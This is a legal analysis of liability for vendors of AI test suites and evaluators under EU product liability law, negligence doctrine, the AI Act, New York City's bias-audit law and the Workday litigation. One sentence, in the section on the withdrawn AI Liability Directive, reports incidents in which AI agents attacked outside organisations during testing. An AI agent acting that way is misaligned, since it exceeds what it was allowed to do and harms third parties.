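Product liability is usually easier for a victim to establish than negligence, because the manufacturer of a defective product must pay even if it was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024), extends this rule to software. It covers products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones.

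Member states have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so an Austrian victim might have to use the old law or sue the state for its delay.

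The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, which would protect researchers who publish a test suite without charging for it.

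Victims can claim for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they used it only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use professionally.

Only individuals can claim for these losses under the directive, so the staffing firm cannot. According to the recitals, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so an applicant cannot claim merely for missing out on a salary. Januschewsky, a software developer, argues that the new rules matter more than the AI Act for small businesses that build software. That could be true for a medical app, but the AI Act matters far more for a CV screener.

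#### Is a test suite part of the product?

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the finished product. The directive defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that is "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the product. This includes a "related service", which is a digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, that the product needs to perform one of its functions.

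A suite that a developer runs only before launch does not seem to fit either definition. Suppose a company tests software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays, then deletes the suite. The company may have connected the two programs during testing, but the software the hospital receives does not contain the suite or need it to work. A component manufacturer is also liable only if its component made the product defective, and the X-ray software was faulty before anyone tested it.

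However, if an evaluator keeps running after launch, checking every X-ray result and blocking the unreliable ones, it performs one of the product's functions and is probably a component. A patient could then sue the vendor if the evaluator let through a result it should have blocked. Whether Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires an agreement may depend on much the same distinction.

#### Could the suite itself be the defective product?

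The patient might do better by arguing that the test suite is itself a defective product. Courts must consider whether a product whose "very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the directive's recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. The manufacturer of an alarm that fails to sound can be liable even though the alarm did not start the fire. A test suite sold to catch dangerous errors in medical software has a similar purpose.

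The vendor could reply that an alarm warns the people in the building, whereas a test suite informs a developer, who then decides what to do. Under the directive, liability also depends on how much safety the public at large is entitled to expect, and most of the public has never heard of the suite.

A vendor could also argue that its test cases are information. In *Krone* (C-65/20, 2021), a newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. The EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. By analogy, a vendor might be liable for a bug in its scoring code but not for a badly chosen set of X-rays. A court could avoid this odd result by treating the code and the X-rays as a single piece of software, but no ruling requires it to.

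Vendors that let customers display their logo also risk being treated as manufacturers, because a company counts as one if it presents itself as having made a product by putting its trademark on it. A badge reading "tested with" a vendor's software would probably not be enough, since it describes a tester. A badge reading "safety guaranteed by" the vendor would be riskier, because the recitals justify the rule partly by the impression that the company is assuming responsibility.

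#### Proof and defences

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In several situations the directive makes this easier through a presumption, which the defendant can always rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
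| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

To get a disclosure order, the claimant needs enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The order covers only relevant evidence that the defendant has, so a patient who sues only the X-ray company cannot use the directive to get the vendor's internal study of its test suite. National procedure might help, or the patient could sue the vendor as well.

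A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a vendor could not plead ignorance of a weakness in judge models that published research had already described. Member states that already deny companies this defence may continue to do so, but any new exclusion must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of products. A component manufacturer also has a defence if the defect was caused by the finished product's design or by instructions from the finished product's manufacturer. The vendor of a live evaluator might use this defence against a customer that insisted on a dangerously low pass mark.

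Contracts cannot limit what an injured person recovers under the directive. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can demand the full amount from any of them, which matters if one is insolvent. Victims generally have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

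### Careless tests and careless statements

Negligence law covers more kinds of harm, but a claimant has to show that the vendor owed them a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to find that duty when someone lost money by relying on a statement prepared for somebody else.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) explains the reluctance. Accountants certified the balance sheet of a New York rubber importer that was in fact insolvent, and gave it 32 numbered copies to show to lenders and others. Ultramares saw one and lent the importer money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for negligence, fearing liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud if they had certified the figures without genuinely believing them. Cardozo's worry applies even more strongly to a test report,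 because a customer can email a PDF to any number of people.

English law is more flexible. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords accepted that someone who makes a careless statement can be liable if they take responsibility for it and another person reasonably relies on it. The bank still won because of its disclaimer.

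*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) narrowed who can rely on a statement. Caparo bought a company whose audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, when they should allegedly have shown a loss of over £400,000. The House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors choose shares. A claimant generally has to show that the statement's author knew who would receive it, at least as a class, and what kind of transaction they would use it for.

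Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, states a similar rule. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to the limited group of people it means to guide, or knows its customer means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. Not every state follows this rule, and New York still allows fewer people to recover.

An employer that bought the CV screener because of a very favorable test report could use these cases against the test vendor. Its chances would depend heavily on how the vendor presented the report. If every page said "for the customer's internal use only", the employer would struggle to justify relying on it. If the vendor advertised reports to "share with your buyers", it identified the readers and the transaction. Standard & Poor's lost the Australian *Bathurst* case partly because it knew investors would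 rely on its rating.

#### When someone suffers physical harm

A physically injured person may have a claim even if they never saw the report. Under section 324A of the same Restatement, a company that takes on a service can be liable for physical harm caused by its carelessness in performing it, if it should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the company had taken over a duty its customer owed the victim, or that someone relied on the service.

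American courts have applied this reasoning to testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), English judges similarly ruled that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed.

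Those testers had examined the actual design or aircraft. A software vendor can argue that it only sold a tool and that the customer did the testing. That argument is convincing if the customer chose the test cases and pass mark, but much less so if the vendor chose both, ran the test on its own servers and issued the report.

#### France and Germany

France is more generous to third parties. Its highest civil court ruled in 2006 that a third party harmed by a breach of contract can sue whoever broke it. In July 2024 the court's commercial chamber added that the defendant can rely on the contract's limits on liability. A French employer might therefore be able to sue the staffing firm's test vendor, but only for as much as the staffing firm could have recovered.

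German negligence law protects health and property but generally not purely financial interests. German courts make an exception when a contract is meant to protect an identifiable outsider, such as a buyer who relies on a report that a valuer prepared for the seller. An employer might fit this exception if the vendor knew that the staffing firm would show the employer its report. A rejected applicant would have more difficulty, because the vendor did not prepare the report to help applicants make a decision.

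### What vendors promise their customers

A well-drafted contract could solve most of the staffing firm's problem. A model addendum in Business Law Today (2024) includes warranties (contractual promises about a product) covering the AI system's accuracy and legal compliance, and an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses, such as those from a third party's claim). Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) recommends that contracts state who is responsible for compliance and who bears any regulatory penalties. Some courts might refuse to let a company pass on a fine for its own misconduct, even if the contract allows it.

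Vendors seldom offer such terms. The website State of AI reports these figures from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and dates their publication through Stanford Law School's CodeX centre to March 2025:

| Term in the vendor's contract | AI vendors | Online software vendors generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Commitment to full regulatory compliance | 17% | Higher, but no figure given |
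| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |

The figures cover AI vendors in general, so companies that sell compliance tests may behave differently. The 17% may also overstate how many vendors would help the staffing firm, because a vendor that promises to comply with regulations may mean only that it will follow the laws that apply to its own business, not that a customer's screener is lawful. Mack observes in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post for CodeX, that vendors often allocate risks in their own favour.

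In its documentation for Compliance Manager, Microsoft warns customers not to treat the tool's recommendations as a guarantee of compliance, and leaves them to judge whether their controls work. In its standard customer agreement, Microsoft promises that online services will meet their service levels, which mostly concern availability. For subscriptions, the agreement has long capped liability at what the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident, and it excludes lost profits.

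Amazon, whose Bedrock platform also offers preset evaluations of AI models, has similar standard terms. It supplies its cloud services "as is" and has long capped liability at the previous 12 months' fees for the services that caused the problem. Under their standard terms, neither company indemnifies a customer whose AI system passes an inadequate test and then harms someone.

A cap based on fees can be very low when testing is cheap. Suppose the staffing firm runs one $12 evaluator every month and also spends €5,000 a month on models and hosting. The cap is $144 if the relevant service is the evaluator, or about €60,000 if it is the whole platform. The firm should find out which applies before it needs to claim.

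Some customers negotiate a "supercap", a higher liability limit for particular kinds of harm, which National Law Review describes as a middle ground between the ordinary cap and unlimited liability. If a specialist vendor charges €10,000 a year and its customer loses €200,000, a cap of one year's fees would cover 5% of the loss, and a supercap of five years' fees would cover 25%. A small staffing firm has little power to demand a supercap from a large cloud company.

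National law can override a cap on a vendor's liability. German courts are particularly strict about standard terms, even between businesses, and generally do not let a vendor use them to limit liability for gross negligence. English law requires many liability limits to be reasonable, and does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Even if these rules removed the cap, the customer would still have to prove that the vendor broke a promise or was careless.

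### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists lighter evidence requirements for claimants, court powers to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help, but only for the harms it covers. The proposal could also have helped people claiming under national law for discrimination or financial loss.

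In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The European Parliament's consumer protection committee considered the law premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

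The proposal would have done little directly against a test vendor. It focused on evidence from the providers and users of high-risk systems, and left national law to decide whether a defendant owed the claimant a duty. But an applicant might have used it to get the staffing firm's test report and learn which vendor's suite the firm had used and what the suite had missed.

Some lawmakers want to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In an October 2026 debate, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and called for a liability law that also covers AI testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission also defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided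 on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Kokalari's answer is incomplete on compensation, because the AI Act lets authorities fine a company but does not give victims a right to damages. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that several lawmakers see gaps in protection for the public and European businesses (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). The lawmakers were mainly reacting to incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing. A new law written for those incidents might not cover a vendor whose test was too easy.

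### Three claims against a vendor

#### The rejected applicant

Suppose a qualified woman applies for a job and the CV screener rejects her. The vendor's suite checked the screener's explanations for hateful language but never compared its scores for men and women. To recover from the vendor for negligence, she would have to prove that:

1. the vendor owed her a duty of care;
2. the suite was carelessly designed for the use the vendor advertised;
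3. an adequate test would have revealed the discrimination;
4. the staffing firm would have fixed the screener or kept it off the market;
5. she would then have had a better chance of getting the job.

Her claim would probably fail at the first step because she lost money without suffering any physical injury and never relied on the report. Her best English authority might be *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer owes a duty to a former employee when it writes a reference, even though the next employer, not the employee, relies on it. But a reference assesses a particular person, much as the screener's score does, and the vendor's report assesses only the screener.

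The last step is also difficult. Suppose a fair screener would shortlist 50% of qualified women but this one shortlists 40%. Of every 100 qualified women, it rejects 60, ten of whom a fair screener would have shortlisted. Without other evidence, the chance that a rejected woman from this group lost her place because of discrimination is 10/60, or about 17%, and English and American courts normally require more than 50%. She could strengthen her case if she got access to the screener and had an expert rerun her CV with only the indications of her sex changed. She might still not have got the job if she had been shortlisted, though some courts award damages for a lost chance.

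A job applicant has a much better claim against the employer than against the test vendor. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also connects CV screening with data protection rules on automated decisions. Those rules are unlikely to help her against a vendor that never handled her application.

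#### The staffing firm

Suppose the employer discovers the discrimination, cancels its contract with the staffing firm and demands compensation. The staffing firm loses €200,000 and wants the vendor to pay. The firm has a contract with the vendor, so it doesn't have to establish that the vendor owed a duty to someone with whom it had no contract. It must show what the vendor promised, how the test suite fell short, and that the shortfall caused its loss.

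If the vendor promised only 200 test cases and a score for hateful language, it delivered both. The vendor could also argue that the staffing firm knew what the screener did and chose the wrong test for it. The AI Act requires the firm to explain in its technical documentation why its metrics are suitable, so that documentation may help the vendor.

The claim is stronger if the vendor made a specific false statement, such as "this suite detects sex discrimination in candidate rankings". The firm could then argue that the vendor broke the contract or misled it into buying. Saved sales emails could help prove what the vendor claimed, although the vendor might point to a clause making the written contract the entire agreement.

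Even if the firm wins on all of this, the cap might limit its recovery to €10,000. It could recover more by proving that the vendor knew the statement was false, since many legal systems do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. Without that proof, suing may cost more than the firm recovers.

#### The injured patient

Suppose the X-ray software, like the model described earlier, looks for chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. It misses 20% of collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Before launch, it passed a preset test in which only two of the positive X-rays showed a patient without a drain. A hospital relying on the software misses a patient's collapsed lung, and the delay causes permanent injury.

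The patient should normally sue the software's manufacturer first, because the Product Liability Directive covers the injury and does not require the patient to prove carelessness. If the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain or explain, the patient may only need to show that the software was probably defective and probably caused the injury. The hospital might also be liable if its doctors should have noticed the problem.

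Suing the vendor is worthwhile if the manufacturer is insolvent or underinsured, as the victims of PIP's breast implants found. The component argument would probably fail, because the hospital's software did not include the test suite. The patient could try the smoke-alarm argument, but would have to answer the objections about information and public expectations.

A negligence claim may have a better chance. The patient would have to prove that the vendor owed patients a duty, that it designed or ran the test carelessly, and that a careful test would have prevented the injury. The evidence on the last point could be strong. The software had a 64% chance (0.8²) of making no mistakes on the test's two relevant X-rays. With 30, the chance would have been about 0.1% (0.8³⁰). A slightly larger test that included that many would almost certainly have exposed the fault, and the manufacturer would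 probably have delayed the launch after seeing the software miss several collapsed lungs.

The claim is most likely to fail on duty. A vendor that sold a general image-recognition test and clearly warned against using it for medical safety could reasonably argue that it never took on the task of protecting patients. A vendor that sold a "clinical safety suite" and issued the passing report itself would look much more like Underwriters' Laboratories or the aircraft inspector.

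### Would liability reduce testing?

Vendors can argue that holding them liable would make everyone less safe. The House of Lords accepted a similar argument in *The Nicholas H* (1995). A surveyor for a classification society, which inspects ships, allowed a damaged ship to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The judges held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because such societies work for the safety of everyone at sea and might act more defensively if they could be sued. Liability would also have added another layer of insurance to a system that already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners.

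Suppose each of a vendor's customers pays €10,000 a year and has a 2% annual chance of losing €200,000 because of a fault in the test. The expected loss is €4,000 per customer a year. If the vendor had to cover it, the price might rise to at least €14,000, and some small companies might stop testing or write a worse test themselves. The vendor might also remove its most useful test cases, such as those for medical errors, to avoid the most expensive claims.

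But the €4,000 loss exists whoever pays for it, and the vendor may be the company best placed to reduce it. If spending €500,000 on better test cases halved the risk, customers would save €2,000 each, or €2 million in total. A vendor with no liability has little reason to spend that money unless customers notice the improvement and pay for it. Under a negligence rule, a vendor would not have to pay for every fault its suite missed, because it would have a good defence if it had checked the test carefully and described its limits honestly.

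The case for protecting test makers from liability is strongest for researchers who give away a test suite, and for claims by distant strangers who have lost only money. It is weaker when a customer paid the vendor and relied on a specific promise. It is weakest when someone is hurt, because the cargo owners in *The Nicholas H* were businesses that could insure their goods, while a patient cannot insure against the failure of a test they do not know exists.

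## Does a vendor's passing result protect the company that relied on it?

A passing result usually helps a company only as evidence that it took care. It does not stop an authority from fining a staffing firm over its CV screener, or a rejected applicant from suing the employer that used the screener.

A law can give a test result one of three effects:

| Effect | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
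| Complete defence | The company wins if it proves that it meets the defence's conditions, even if its system caused harm | Texas protects some companies that discover their own violations through testing |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court or authority assumes that the company complied until someone proves otherwise | The AI Act's presumption for systems that follow a cited harmonised standard |
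| Evidence of care | The court or authority weighs the result with everything else it knows | Connecticut's new law on hiring tools |

Suppose a rejected applicant shows that the screener scored her CV higher when an expert changed only the sex given on it. If the passing result gave the staffing firm a complete defence, she would still lose. If it created a presumption that the firm had complied, she could use the comparison to rebut that presumption. If the result were only evidence, she could also argue that it deserved little weight because the suite never compared men with women.

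### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

A provider can use a vendor's passing result only as evidence of compliance. The staffing firm declares compliance under its sole responsibility, so it cannot defend itself to an authority by blaming the platform's test suite. If the screener does not meet the Act's technical requirements, the firm has broken the law even if all 200 results were genuine.

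A vendor's passing result matters more when the authority sets a fine. Under Article 99(7), authorities must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, how far it cooperated, whether it reported the problem itself and what it did to reduce the harm. They also consider how many people the system affected and the size of the company. The Act gives no formula for combining these factors.

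If the staffing firm has a turnover of €4 million, the 3% limit for a small company caps its fine at €120,000. Suppose the firm checked that the test suite was suitable for its product, later found discrimination that the suite had missed, told the authority and withdrew the screener. It might get a small fine or a warning. A firm that filed the report without reading it and ignored two complaints from employers could expect a much larger fine for the same fault.

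It is unclear whether an authority could fine a provider that had not been careless. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that fines under EU data protection law require intent or negligence. The AI Act uses similar words to list negligence among its factors for setting fines, but it lacks another provision that the Court relied on. Even if the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider that should have known about the problem would be at fault.

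A passing result also offers less protection once new evidence contradicts it. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The staffing firm could not rely on a passing result from March if three employers told it in June that the screener was rejecting women.

An employer that buys the screener needs less protection under the Act because, as a deployer, it does not have to repeat the provider's tests. It can point to the provider's declaration and CE marking to show that it bought the screener responsibly. But it cannot use those documents to excuse ignoring the instructions or continuing to use the screener despite signs of a serious risk.

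A vendor's passing result helps little against a discrimination claim. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), a Dutch employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because its insurer would not cover her sick pay. The Court of Justice held that if a member state uses civil liability to enforce the ban on sex discrimination, it cannot require the victim to prove fault. An employer that sincerely trusted a vendor's test would therefore struggle to use that trust as a defence. It could try to justify a hiring criterion that indirectly disadvantages women, but it would have to show that the criterion was appropriate and necessary for the job.

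### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

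The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the screener selects, then divides it by the highest share among the groups to get an "impact ratio". If the screener selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this screener would just meet the threshold.

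The law sets no minimum ratio. According to the City of New York's official guidance, the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although discrimination laws still apply. It also does not limit candidates' right to sue. An audit therefore protects an employer from a penalty for not having one, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue.

The platform's report on 200 preset cases would not be enough. An auditor can't have helped develop or distribute the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The auditor must also report results by sex, race and combinations of the two. A vendor may commission an independent audit and give it to customers, but the employer is still responsible for making sure the audit took place.

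#### When employers can share an audit

The city's rules normally require historical data, which shows how the tool treated real candidates. Several employers may share an audit that pools their data, but an employer may rely on that audit only if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool before. An employer may rely on test data, such as invented applicants, only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The city lets the auditor decide how much data is enough.

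Pooling employers' data helps a small employer with few applicants, but it can hide how the tool performs for that employer. The rules set no minimum share for each employer's data, and the employers may be hiring for completely different jobs. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the tool selects 50% of men at every employer. It selects 30% of the 250 women who applied to one firm and 48% of the women who applied elsewhere. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.95, and the firm can lawfully publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.60.

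#### What researchers found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that carry enough weight in an employment decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Where the investigators found no audit, the employer might have had no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or hidden a bad result. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

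In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 published reports. More than half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which signals a possible problem. But readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average about the same for every group, so they produce impact ratios close to 1 however the real tool behaves.

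Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, and the auditor leaves out 25 applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 125 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Using worst-case assumptions like this, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

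One auditor labelled tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Researchers found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool.

#### How the city enforces the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, in an audit that DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. An employer whose bias audit the city reviewed before 2025 therefore has little reason to feel safe.

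The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city promised better reviews of bias audits but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement.

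The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same basic duties and warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

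### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains the legal theory. US employment discrimination laws cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, so a vendor may be directly liable if employers delegate part of the hiring process to it.

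In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue a claim of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. According to his allegations, Workday's software did a traditional hiring job by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In the judge's contrasting example, described in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, and the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent because the employer chose the rule.

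An agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that employers can still switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or cancel the contract. This is a reasonable answer, but customers have similar powers over many suppliers that nobody would call agents. The stronger argument for treating Workday as an agent is that it allegedly helps decide which applicants advance.

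An employer can still be liable when the vendor acts as its agent, so Mobley could have sued the employers as well as the vendor. Under the court's distinction, employers also remain responsible for criteria they set themselves. If an employer sets the software to reject anyone with a two-year career break, it will struggle to blame the vendor's AI for the effect on mothers. If it simply switches on the vendor's ranking feature, both companies may have to defend the results.

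A company that only tests hiring software would probably fall outside the theory, since it neither rejects nor recommends applicants. The staffing firm in the example is much more like Workday. The passing report might help the firm argue that the screener had no unlawful effect, but evidence from real applications would normally be more persuasive.

#### The case in late 2026

In May 2025 Judge Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a nationwide group. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

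The most relevant ruling for companies that rely on vendors' tests came on 29 May 2026, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. An employer might therefore learn during a lawsuit that its vendor's tests exist but be unable to see them. US courts also generally don't let a company that uses its own privileged tests as a defence disclose the good results and withhold the bad ones.

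Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. The district judge asked for reconsideration of whether Workday possessed the data, and in July the court found that it did not, because its contracts prevent it from freely accessing customers' accounts. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed.

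On 10 November Workday asked the court to reject a full class action and break up the group bringing age claims. It said that it was a software vendor that had made none of the hiring decisions, and that customers configure the features themselves. The court will hear the class action request on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases, because an April 2025 executive order told them to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. But applicants can still sue for disparate impact in hiring, because the order did not repeal the statute that allows it.

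### US state laws that reward testing

| State law | What can help a company | Legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Discovering its own violation through testing, or through internal review while following a recognised framework | Complete defence against the state | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Complying with the Act's detailed duties | Presumption of reasonable care | Repealed before it took effect |
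| Colorado's 2024 Act | Finding and fixing a violation while following a recognised framework | Complete defence | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Records that suggest reasonable care | Evidence at most | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Testing for bias | Evidence | Due to start on 1 October 2027 |
| California's employment rules | Testing for bias, and the response to it | Evidence | In force since October 2025 |

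The Texas law is the most generous, but a clean report does not trigger its defence, because the company must have discovered a violation, for example through a simulated attack or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company also substantially follows a recognised framework, such as the one for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A pass may still help, because the Texas law prohibits only intentional discrimination and does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, but an applicant can still sue under federal law.

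Neither version of Colorado's law is in force. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and the 2024 Act will never take effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

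Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new version of the law removes the special defences, but also the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main duty companies needed them for. Existing discrimination laws still apply. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will keep using governance frameworks to show reasonable care, although the new law replaces internal governance requirements with duties to inform consumers.

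Under Connecticut's law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider evidence of testing. Cunningham and Witt point out that the law does not require a bias audit. California's rules are more specific about what makes such evidence persuasive, listing the quality, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and the company's response. A two-year-old pass on the wrong test would carry little weight under these criteria, and the lack of any testing can count against an employer.

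### What reasonable reliance requires

Where carelessness matters, as in a negligence claim or when an authority sets a fine, the company has to show that it had good reasons to trust the test. US federal agencies dealt with a similar question in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Employers could use a test publisher's validity study if, among other conditions, it covered a similar job, but they remained responsible for compliance. The guidelines did not accept a publisher's reputation or promotional material as a substitute for evidence.

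The company should start by comparing the test with how it will use the system. New York's audits of scoring tools count how many people in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the highest scorers, so an accurate audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 for both men and women, and standard deviations of 12 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median of 50, so the audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 65, it will interview 10.6% of the men and 3.0% of the women, a ratio of 0.29.

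The company should also ask where the cases came from, whether they describe real applicants, which jobs they cover, how many belong to each group and how many have missing information. For a pooled audit, it should ask for its own figures separately. It should check which version of the tool the auditor tested, and when.

Checking the judge model can be fairly simple. The staffing firm could write ten explanations that an experienced recruiter would clearly reject, mix them with ordinary ones and run the evaluator on them all. If the judge model has an independent 50% chance of missing each faulty explanation, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Catching all ten would not prove that it detects subtle bias, but missing four would be a good reason not to rely on its passes.

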